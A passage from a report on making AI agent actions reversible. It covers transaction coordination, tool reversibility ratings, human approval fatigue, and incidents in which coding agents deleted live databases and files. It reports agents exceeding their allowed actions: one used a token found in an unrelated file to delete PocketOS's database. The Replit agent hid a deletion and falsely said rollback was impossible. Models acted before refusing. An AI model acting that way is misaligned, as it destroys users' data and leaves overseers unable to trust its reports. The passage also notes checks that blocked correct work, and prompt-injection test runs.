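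While the agent works, a small adapter around each tool records what the agent reads and what it may change. Local changes that can wait stay in a buffer. Reversible actions in outside services, such as booking a hotel, happen immediately, and the adapter keeps the instructions for cancelling them. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, are held back, and the agent receives a notice that the message is queued.

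Once all the calls in a transaction have returned, the program that coordinates the agents seals it, and nothing more can join. Atomix then waits until no earlier conflicting work can arrive. For every resource r, such as the order, it keeps a number called the frontier, which shows how far the earlier work on that resource has finished. A transaction T with number e(T) can commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T)

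for every resource that T has read or changed. The order's frontier reaches 8 only after transaction 7 has either committed or been cancelled.

Before committing, Atomix also checks whether anything the agent read has changed since. If transaction 7 cancelled the order, the second agent's information is out of date, so Atomix aborts transaction 8 and the agent starts again from the cancelled order. Otherwise transaction 8 commits and the emails go out.

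The final check covers the time an agent spends thinking between calls. A language model may read an order, plan for several seconds and then write, and a lock held only during each call doesn't protect the order while the model plans.

Other systems have parts of this design. Zhu and colleagues describe SagaLLM (2025) as combining lasting records of the agents' context with independent checks and compensation. In Mohammadi and colleagues' comparison, SagaLLM protects agents against outdated plans but has no gate for irreversible effects. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, the agent system STRATUS (2025) uses a safety rule called transactional no-regression as a rollback mechanism. The review recommends such rules for agents generally.

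### Failed calls and unwanted emails

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests to an online shop. They made tool calls fail at random and counted a task as clean only if it succeeded and left no duplicates or half-finished changes. They compared Atomix with their own versions of other methods, including sagas and checkpoint replay, which restores the workflow's saved state and reruns the rest.

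| Method | No failures (10 tasks) | 10% of calls fail (30 tasks) | 30% of calls fail (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Sagas | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| No transactions | 50% | 27% | 0% |

The four other methods completed 3 to 7% of tasks when 30% of calls failed. Atomix and checkpoint replay differed by one task out of 30, which is too little to show that either is better, and a larger comparison with 114 runs also found no statistically significant difference. The samples are so small that Atomix scored higher with some failures than with none. The large gap between these two methods and the other four is more convincing, but part of it is specific to this benchmark. On two other benchmarks, one with websites and one with desktop programs, a method that combines locks, a log and rollback also came fairly close to Atomix.

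Atomix and checkpoint replay differed when an email was involved. In 500 trials, the researchers cancelled the task for one of five reasons, such as a tool failure or outdated information, so its email should never have gone out.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try, confirm or cancel | 0 |
| Locks, log and rollback | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix, with email misclassified | 300 |
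| Sagas | 400 |
| No transactions | 500 |

Sagas failed because they compensate only after the email has gone. Checkpoint replay failed whenever a tool broke or timed out, because rerunning the steps sent the email again. All the methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't achieve its result by blocking everything.

Two other methods did just as well as Atomix, but only after the researchers wrote special code for the email tool. "Try, confirm or cancel" needed about 50 lines of code per tool and the locking method about 30, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter, so Atomix saves a modest amount of code. The important step is holding back the email, and a team with two or three tools that act on the outside world could do that without Atomix.

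The row with the misclassified email is the most worrying, because the gate depends entirely on a label that a programmer wrote. The experiment shows what happens when such a label is wrong, but not how often people and models get them wrong. Mohammadi and colleagues also tested other mistakes in the adapters. When an adapter listed too few of the resources that a call touched, 66 of 200 trials ended with conflicting changes. Listing too many only made agents wait more.

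Atomix also doesn't check whether an action makes sense. The researchers gave it 22 transactions with invalid content, and it committed all 22. When they added a check before the commit, it stopped all 22. For the shop, this check would compare refund amounts with the old prices, and the shop has to write it.

The overhead was about 7 microseconds per step, far below that of Xu's program, but the prototype runs in a single process on one workstation, and only unit tests support the claim that it prevents duplicates after a crash. The models are also old. The shop tasks used GPT-4.1, and the other two benchmarks used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A newer model would look things up more often before retrying, as one did in LIMBO, and this would probably narrow the gap in clean tasks. A newer model would make less difference to the emails, because no model can retrieve a sent message.

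### Agents that share orders

In a further test, Mohammadi and colleagues had four agents work on the same orders at once, some trying to cancel an order while others changed its address. They counted how often both contradictory changes went through. They ran each method 100 times, using a fixed pause in place of the time a model would take to respond.

| Method | Conflicts per run | Average wait, same orders | Average wait, different orders |
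|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.97 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| A lock for each call | 4.91 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| One lock for the whole workflow | 0 | 112 ms | 45 ms |
| Atomix | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |

The results were similar when the agents used a real model, GPT-4o-mini. Unprotected agents caused three conflicts per run with four agents and seven with eight, while there were still none with Atomix.

The rows show that agents can be coupled through data or in time. Unprotected agents are coupled through data, because one agent's change silently invalidates another's plan, even though they never wait for one another and so look loosely coupled in Perrow's sense. A single lock prevents this but makes agents queue even when they work on unrelated orders. The queue grows with the number of agents, and at 64 agents each task waited 2.4 seconds on average. A safeguard can therefore tighten a pipeline's coupling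 in time.

Atomix limits the coupling to agents that use the same record. In a separate measurement, it completed 5.09 transactions per step when the agents used different resources and 1.66 when they all used the same ones, while a single lock completed 1.00 in both cases. The amount of slack therefore depends on how the shop divides its work. If ten agents serve separate customers, the rest can continue when one fails, but agents that all update one price table must work in nearly a fixed sequence, whatever software coordinates them.

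The frontier also connects agents, because an agent that hangs holds up every later transaction on the same resource until the coordinating program stops waiting for it. All 200 transactions waited when the researchers stopped the frontier from advancing, and all 200 committed in the wrong order when they let it advance too early. The safety of every agent on that resource therefore depends on one program managing the frontier correctly, much as Downer's spare parts depend on the switch that activates them.

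A harder test combined four agents, shared orders, failing calls and an irreversible confirmation. At a 10% failure rate, Atomix finished 84% of runs without any conflict, duplicate or unwanted message, compared with 67% for unprotected agents. At 30%, the figures were 65% and 17%. Three other methods, including the single lock, did about as well as Atomix. Even with the best methods, about a third of runs went wrong at the 30% rate. The researchers chose that rate to stress the methods, and it is much higher than a company would normally see.

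Agents also affect each other through what they write. If the refund agent puts a wrong amount in its summary and the email agent copies it, no two changes conflict and every transaction can commit. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) addresses this by using a graph to track which steps depend on which. When a step fails, the software notifies the later steps that relied on it and rolls back or replans only those. This limits the cascade, provided someone notices the failure before any of the later steps sends anything out.

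*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* reports that in the study ResMAS (2026), agents' resilience to another agent's failure depended on which agents communicated with each other and on the instructions they were given. The researchers improved resilience by changing both.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tracks information through a task and holds back all outward actions until the task has been checked as a whole. In the paper's example, an agent reads a log that contains a password-like key, summarises it and posts the summary to a company chat. Each step looks reasonable, and only the path from the log to the chat reveals the leak. Chen and colleagues tested 45 such workflows, all of which ended in a forbidden effect when run without protection. Methods based on existing defences, most of which look at one call or message at a time, stopped 14 before the effect occurred, and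 Cordon stopped all 45. Rolling back local changes took about 4 milliseconds.

These workflows broke rules the researchers had stated in advance. A refund of €12 instead of €21 would break no such rule, and it would reach the customer unless the shop had given the software a way to check the amount.

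## How common irreversible actions are, and how reliably they are recognised

Atomix let 300 of 500 unwanted emails through when its researchers mislabelled email. How well gating works therefore depends on how many actions must be held back and whether programmers, models or reviewers recognise them.

### An inventory of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers, using five classes that describe what someone could still put right after a call had worked as requested.

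| Class in the registry | Closest of the three classes used so far | Tools | Share | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | None, because nothing changes | 333 | 62.1% | Act freely |
| Restorable | Restorable | 31 | 5.8% | Act, then tell someone |
| Compensable | Compensable | 18 | 3.4% | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Restorable if a person with the right access has a copy, otherwise unclear | 39 | 7.3% | Ask every time |
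| Irreversible | Irreversible | 115 | 21.5% | Never act alone |

This collection scores 0.68 on the reversibility ratio of Zhai and colleagues, because 364 of the 536 tools either only read or have an exact undo. But 333 of those 364 only read, so they have nothing to undo. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are irreversible and only 31 (15%) are restorable.

The 57% is partly a result of cautious rating. Waghmare and Sufi first rate each tool by the broadest effect it can have, so an SQLite tool that runs any update command counts as irreversible, even though a saved copy of the old value was enough to reverse a simple update in their own tests. For 40 tools, extra rules lower the rating when a call is recognisably harmless. The ratings are still drafts, which Waghmare and Sufi wrote and checked with AI help.

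### Makers' labels and a second opinion

A company that doesn't want to rate its tools by hand could use the labels supplied by the tools' makers. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or "open-world", meaning it deals with outside systems. The protocol warns against trusting these hints unless the server is trustworthy.

Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes and could compare 481 tools. The hint-based class differed from their classification for 118 of them, about a quarter. It was stricter for 85 tools and laxer for 33. Some disagreement is unavoidable because no combination of hints can express "compensable".

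A disagreement between the hints and the registry matters most when it changes whether the gate stops a call. If the gate stops every call rated compensable or worse, this affects 61 tools. If it used the hints instead of the registry, it would stop calls to 41 tools that it would otherwise let through, which would take up people's time. It would also let through calls to 20 tools that it would otherwise stop. The registry rates 14 of those 20 as irreversible, and the makers' hints mark ten of the 14 as read-only.

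The registry itself may be wrong, so Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Sufi's ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, were stricter for 67 and were laxer for six. The check was hardly independent, because Sufi is one of the registry's two authors, and an AI system proposed the ratings for 139 of the tools, which Sufi then approved in batches. The sample also included every tool from the two smallest classes, so the 51% match rate doesn't measure the accuracy of the whole registry.

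The sample contained all 31 tools that the registry calls restorable. After the review, only two tools in the entire sample had that rating, and the number rated irreversible had risen from 34 to 65. The review and the registry made different assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen a change and who could reverse it. The answers to both questions depend on where a company uses a tool, and no one can tell from a registry whether an agent will edit a private draft or a page that customers are reading.

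### Approval requests in recorded runs

Sorting actions by reversibility might at least reduce how often a gate requires a person's approval. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks and counting the calls that would have needed approval under different gates. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted malicious instructions in the material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the harmful actions in the table are the 29 that the researchers could trace to a particular call.

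| Gate | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions stopped, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about high-severity actions only | 1,087 | 9 |
| Asks before every write | 1,895 | 18 |
| Uses reversibility classes and tracks what the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, with saved copies of some files | 1,903 | 29 |

The reversibility gate requested a human decision nine times more than the crude rule that stops every write. Saved copies, which make some file changes restorable, removed only one request from the ordinary runs, so undo spared people almost no decisions in these tasks.

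The gate stopped 11 more harmful actions than the crude rule in attacks, but all 11 depended on the assumption that visiting a web page can leak what the agent has read. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the gate stopped 18 harmful actions, the same number as the crude rule. A replay also can't show whether a person would have refused any of these requests.

### Irreversible actions in real use

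Like the reversibility ratio, an inventory does not measure how often agents call each tool. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API. Claude classified each call based on the call itself, its instructions and the conversation so far.

By this measure, only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%).

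Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data, but they checked the method on internal data. In that check, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73% figure for human involvement is an upper limit. Claude also couldn't distinguish real actions from tests. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and long coding sessions with many small edits contribute many calls to such a sample, which probably lowers the irreversible share. The figures cover only Anthropic's customers in late 2025 and early 2026.

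The 0.8% is compatible with the registry's 21.5%, because an agent may read forty files for each email it sends. The two studies also differ in that Claude estimated the consequence of each call, whereas the registry's ratings are usually based first on the worst a tool can do.

Even a small share of irreversible calls can add up to many. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of calls were irreversible, or about 8,000. At that rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would make 80 irreversible calls a day, or 29,200 a year. If one in a hundred of those were a mistake, the company would make 292 irreversible mistakes a year.

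The share also adds up over a long task. If every call has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a run of n calls contains at least one such call is

1 − 0.992ⁿ.

This gives 15% for 20 calls, 55% for 100 and 98% for 500. In practice, irreversible calls cluster. Many coding tasks contain none, while the shop's repair ends by sending several hundred emails.

Irreversible calls are rare enough that a person could review all 80 a day, provided someone can identify them. The reversibility gate in the replay would have stopped 22% of calls in ordinary runs, or about 2,200 requests a day at this company. A program that classified both kinds of call with 95% accuracy would flag 76 of the 80 irreversible calls and 496 of the 9,920 others, so reviewers would check 572 requests a day to catch 76 irreversible ones. The other four irreversible calls would go through each day without review.

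### Effects that a list of tools misses

Even if every tool were labelled correctly, a call could still have effects that its label doesn't mention. Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026), in *Agent Mesh*, analysed 147 incidents from 81 runs of a commercial platform on which agents write, test and repair software. The agents had only seven tools and no command line. They worked in a copy-on-write workspace, which kept crashed or repeated attempts from changing the project's files twice.

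The platform could not recognise when other effects were repeated. Saving a file could automatically start other programs, and the agents' work also led to package installations, database writes and paid requests to model providers. One service kept its event log outside the workspace, where 21 events accumulated over four hours and six attempts at the same job. A test that expected exactly one event also counted those left by earlier attempts, so the new attempt failed although its code was correct. In the shop, a "restorable" file edit could similarly start a program that publishes the file.

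The platform's checks also blocked correct work in 12 incidents. In the worst, a wrong diagnosis had restricted an agent to a set of files that didn't include the faulty one, and the agent used 107 turns without getting any change accepted. A company that makes its checks stricter to catch more irreversible actions should also expect them to block more correct work.

Shaikh and colleagues diagnosed their own platform, and their log is biased towards failures that someone thought worth recording. They give no breakdown of all 147 incidents, so we can tell from the log that effects escape containment, but not how often.

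Research on agents with long-term memory has rarely addressed recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on the subject. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offered any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery from corrupted stored information succeeded, or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues searched especially hard for work on rollback and oversight, so the low count is unlikely to reflect a careless search, though they call their counts scoping estimates. UndoBench and similar tests do measure recovery from failed tool calls. The surveyed works lack such measurements for wrong records that stay in an agent's memory and influence its later decisions.

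### Whether models hold back

The model that makes a call might itself recognise that it should stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair and refuse or ask about the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or contradictory evidence. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pair completely right.

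| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should hold back | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The models were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that involved such changes and in 61.8% of those that were only requests for information. This is the most important result for gating, because a company that relies on the model's caution needs the model to be more cautious before it sends an email or makes a payment.

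In 115 runs (2.6%), the agent acted first and refused afterwards. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. Such a refusal delays detection, as do the false reports of success in LIMBO. In a separate failure, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance of the simulated account stopped them.

In 74% of the failures where the warning appeared during the work, the agent had already received the warning from a tool and went ahead anyway, so more information wouldn't have prevented most of these failures.

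Each model attempted each task once. Language models wrote the tasks, although three people judged 94 to 98% of a sample to be well designed. Newer models are now in use and may do better, but general progress doesn't guarantee it. Successive Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek lines got worse at it even as they improved at acting.

An agent can also recognise that an action is forbidden and still prefer it. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 60 situations in which a tool call was possible but broke a stated rule. They asked each model to allow or block the call, and separately measured how strongly it favoured that call over the alternatives. Qwen3-32B chose "block" but preferred the forbidden call in 16 cases, Mistral Small in 35 and Gemma 3 in all 60.

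To find out why, the researchers altered the models' internal activity. Pushing a model's verdict firmly towards "block" affected its choice of action at most 3.6% as much as a change aimed directly at the action. Yet writing "block" into the model's input shifted its preference strongly. So a verdict seems to work better as an instruction from outside than as a judgement the model forms internally, which favours having a separate program enforce it. The experiment measured preferences between written options in fairly small models, not calls that agents actually made.

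### Looking for an inverse before acting

A separate program can also try to determine whether an action is reversible. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built one that runs before each call that would change something and looks for a way to reverse or offset the change. For every tool that makes changes, a person first records which other tool reverses or offsets it, how confident they are in this (w, from 0 to 1), and how much the reversal loses (l, from 0 to 1). An exact reversal scores w, a compensation scores w × (1 − l), and an irreversible action scores 0.

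If reversing a call takes several steps, the reversal gets the lowest of their scores. POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete way to reverse it or if the score is below 0.80. For example, POLAR allows a hotel booking with w = 0.95 and a cancellation loss of 0.10, which scores 0.855, but blocks it if the loss is 0.20, which lowers the score to 0.76.

The researchers tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR raised the average score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The table shows the scores of three of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

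| Model | Airline, no gate | Airline, POLAR | Shop, no gate | Shop, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

In the shop, POLAR mostly blocked returns and exchanges, which are hard to reverse but are what customers ask for. The same would happen to an agent whose job is to issue refunds. An irreversible action may be the right one, so a gate has to be able to pass the request to someone who can approve it.

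Even the gains for the airline may have little to do with finding ways to reverse actions. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, a version that had no inverses, and so refused nearly every change, gained 0.087, while the full version gained 0.080. Kang and colleagues never carried out any of the reversals that POLAR found, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

### How carefully people read approval requests

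If neither labels nor models are reliable, a person has to decide, and the evidence suggests that people are less reliable than one might expect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. The approval rate alone is weak evidence that users miss dangerous requests, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

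Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same problem as approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying attention. At the replay's average of 1.57 requests per ordinary run, a reviewer would reach the fiftieth request after about 32 runs.

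The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a programmer with something to lose. But other evidence points the same way. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that people explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. Rules that participants had written in advance stopped fewer such actions than requiring approval for each action did.

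The wording of an approval request can make a careful decision impossible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reported problems partly to user review. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do to their files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

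Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and their results suggest that people want to treat risky actions differently. Participants set firmer boundaries around destructive commands and sensitive data than around small, limited changes, though time pressure and trust in the agent also affected how closely they looked. The researchers recommend that requests make clear whether an action is reversible.

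With experience, people also move from approving actions to watching the agent. In Anthropic's autonomy study, newer Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Like GoEX's after-the-fact reviews, watching the agent suits code edits better than emails.

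Anthropic uses a classifier to review each call and block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In the company's test of its own product, the classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 "clearly dangerous" commands, or 89%. Such commands are easier to spot than a refund of the wrong amount. Adding a human reviewer after the classifier would have helped little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

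People may do better when they review larger units of work. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users surely reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but the rejections still show that people read the plans. The shop could ask for one decision on a table of 300 refunds, with the old price next to each amount, instead of 300 separate approvals.

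## Accident reports on deletions and deployments

Accident reports describe cases in which backups or rollbacks failed, or in which people wrongly believed that they had failed, even though deletions and bad deployments should be easy to undo. A copy is enough to reverse a deletion, and storage is cheap. A bad deployment should be nearly as easy to reverse, because the previous version of the program still exists.

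### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's live database, which was hosted by Railway. Cursor belongs to a company separate from both Anthropic and Railway, but news reports confuse the three. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, writes that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls it Railway's code editor. The best evidence comes from PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and from a Railway employee, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

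The agent was working in the staging environment when it hit a credentials problem, which it tried to fix by deleting a volume, a storage disk rented from Railway. For that it needed a token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage PocketOS's web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. One request, which took nine seconds by Crane's account, deleted the volume that held the live database.

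The deletion also seemed to erase the volume's backups, because Railway stored them on the same volume. Crane appealed publicly to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still didn't know whether anyone could recover the data. When people came to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The backup didn't include the newest customers, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

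A usable copy of the data still existed. Railway keeps a second set of backups at another site in case of hardware failure or a disaster. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's request made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website. On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib reports that both Crane and Cooper said the restore took 30 minutes from when Cooper got involved. The starting time is unclear, since Crane's first post already quotes a reply from Cooper.

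In the inequality D + U < E, detection (D) took at most ten minutes. The restore itself took about 30 minutes, but most of U was the time it took to reach someone who knew about the second copy and had access to it. This deletion fits Waghmare and Sufi's "hard to recover" class well.

Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens for a single project or environment, but admits that its website didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to one environment might not have prevented the deletion. Managing the live site's web addresses presumably requires access to the live environment, and a token with that access could still have deleted the volume unless Railway also limited the token to particular operations.

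Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to cancel, but a deletion sent through the programming interface took effect at once. People mostly use the website and agents mostly use the programming interface, so the route without this slack was the one agents usually took. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to the programming interface and also delays the deletion of backups. A company that classifies its agents' actions should therefore check each route separately, since the same deletion was easy to cancel on the website but hard to recover from through the programming interface.

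### Replit's rollback

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with an agent from the programming platform Replit. According to SaaStr, despite repeated instructions to leave the code alone, the agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, then tried to conceal the deletion.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly answered that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, which may mean starting the rollback without the agent's help. According to Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, a rollback included database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that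 the agent had no access to the right internal documents, TechTarget reports.

Lemkin could restore a good copy, so the main obstacle was the agent's false claim that recovery was impossible. Such a claim lengthens U, whereas the false reports of success in the LIMBO experiments made errors harder to detect. If Lemkin had believed the agent and begun re-entering the records by hand, a later rollback would have erased that work too.

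The deletion reached live data because the app used one database for both development and live use. Replit responded by separating the two automatically and keeping the agent out of the live database by default. The rollback covered the development environment, and it probably restored the live data only because both were in the same database. Live databases now have their own scheduled backups. Replit warns that restoring a backup replaces the current data, which customers can then get back only with help from its support staff, so a mistaken restore can also be hard to undo.

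### A live database in place of a test one

On 28 July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 reset the live database of a developer's personal website, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The agent was using Prisma, a program that changes a database's structure through recorded steps called migrations. Prisma tests these steps on a disposable "shadow database". The agent gave Prisma the live database's address in place of the shadow database's, and Prisma wiped all 22 tables.

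The command was "migrate diff". Prisma explains that this command empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. A reviewer who saw only the name could easily think the command was read-only, so an approval gate would need to show which database the command was about to empty.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how the agent noticed the damage within minutes and told the developer at once. Backups and other sources held most of the content but not all of it, so the developer had to rebuild part of the site despite the agent's prompt, honest report.

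People make this mistake without agents too. *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post by azarapersi on Railway's help forum, describes running the same command with the same result and mentions no agent. Prisma has since decided to remove the hazard. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) announces that Prisma 8 has no shadow database and no reset command. Dulac and colleagues recommend removing a hazard over adding redundancy because removing it makes the system simpler.

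Limiting the commands allowed on one route is less reliable. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a company whose automated deployments could run only two safe Prisma commands. An agent in a separate session picked up the live database's address from a settings file and, as at Railway, took a route that the safeguard didn't cover.

Another agent destroyed a whole live system in an accident reported in March 2026. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the course site DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers and databases to match a written description. According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the software to misidentify what was safe to delete. It removed the site's network, services and database, which held years of course data. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire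 Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* adds that the agent had been trying to delete duplicates it had created by mistake. The hosting company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), restored the data within 24 hours. Terraform can recreate a database server from its description, but not the records stored on it.

### Which copies survived

Whether a saved copy helped depended largely on where it was stored. In September 2026 Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, although its user had told it to change only a test copy. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, traces the mistake to a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another. 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив* adds that the Git database was also deleted. Git normally keeps a project's history inside the project folder, so the history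 is lost with the folder unless someone has copied it elsewhere.

In November the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. According to Cross, the files were recoverable only because the storage service Dropbox kept earlier versions outside Claude's reach. Dropbox normally repeats a deletion on every connected computer, so a synchronised copy on a second laptop would probably have disappeared too.

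An October 2026 case probably involved no agent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeated a Swedish newspaper's claim that an agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated, blamed human error and said no AI was involved. The backup had failed, but the raw footage survived. Editors now have to cut the season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026).

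| Case | Saved copy | Lost with the original? | Who could restore it | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Backups on the volume, and more at another site | The second set survived | Railway's staff | Within 10 minutes |
| Replit | Earlier state of the database | No, though the agent said so | Lemkin | Unclear, since the agent hid the deletion |
| DataTalks.Club | A copy at AWS | No | AWS staff | During the deletion |
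| Personal website | Incomplete backups | No | The developer | A few minutes |
| 48,000 files | Git history in the same folder | Yes | Nobody, from that copy | Soon afterwards, when the agent admitted it |
| Professor's notes | Version history at Dropbox | No | The Dropbox account's owner | Unclear |
| Television season (no agent, says TV4) | A failed backup, and raw footage | The footage survived | Editors, by repeating the work | Unclear |

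Failures were detected quickly in the cases where the detection time is known. In the wider collection of incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, failures often went undetected. A missing database is hard to overlook because the programs that need it stop working, while a wrong price can look normal. Better detection would therefore have changed little in these deletion cases. They differed mainly in whether a complete copy was out of the agent's reach and how quickly someone could get to it.

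### Delayed deletion and separate backups

Delayed deletion restores slack by leaving time between the request and its effect. In the simplified code that Abdelwahab published, Railway's software schedules the deletion for later instead of deleting the volume at once. If the programming interface had worked this way in April, Crane could probably have cancelled the deletion ten minutes after the request, without Cooper's help.

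The delay must be long enough for someone to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at five on a Friday afternoon, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday at five, 16 hours before the staff return on Monday at nine. The delay also covers only the kind of deletion it was built for. Prisma emptied the tables inside a database without deleting any disk, so a delay on deleting volumes would not have helped the developer in July. Nor does the delay protect data from an agent that is allowed to empty the recycle bin.

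A separate backup still works after the delay has run out, provided the agent can't delete it with the passwords it has. The shop could keep its backups in a second account and let the agents' account add backups but not remove them. If the shop backs up at two in the morning and an agent deletes the orders at three in the afternoon, restoring the backup loses 13 hours of orders. To recover those too, the shop has to copy the database's log to the second account and replay it up to just before the deletion.

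Perrow distinguishes planned buffers from those that happen to be at hand, which he associates with loose coupling. Railway planned the second set of backups used in the PocketOS recovery for hardware failures and natural disasters, but they worked just as well against an agent's mistake. The planned backups therefore gave Railway some of the unplanned slack of a loosely coupled system.

Recovery can also cause a deletion. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home folder for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error. Cleaning up a failed attempt requires permission to delete, so an agent allowed to undo its own work can also delete work that belongs to someone else.

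### Why successful undos rarely make news

These cases don't show how often undo fails, because nobody writes an article when an agent drops a table in a test copy and someone restores it a minute later. If only the failures reached the news, undo would look useless even if it worked 999 times in 1,000. Agents on Neon roll back far more often than people do, and almost none of those rollbacks will ever appear in an incident database.

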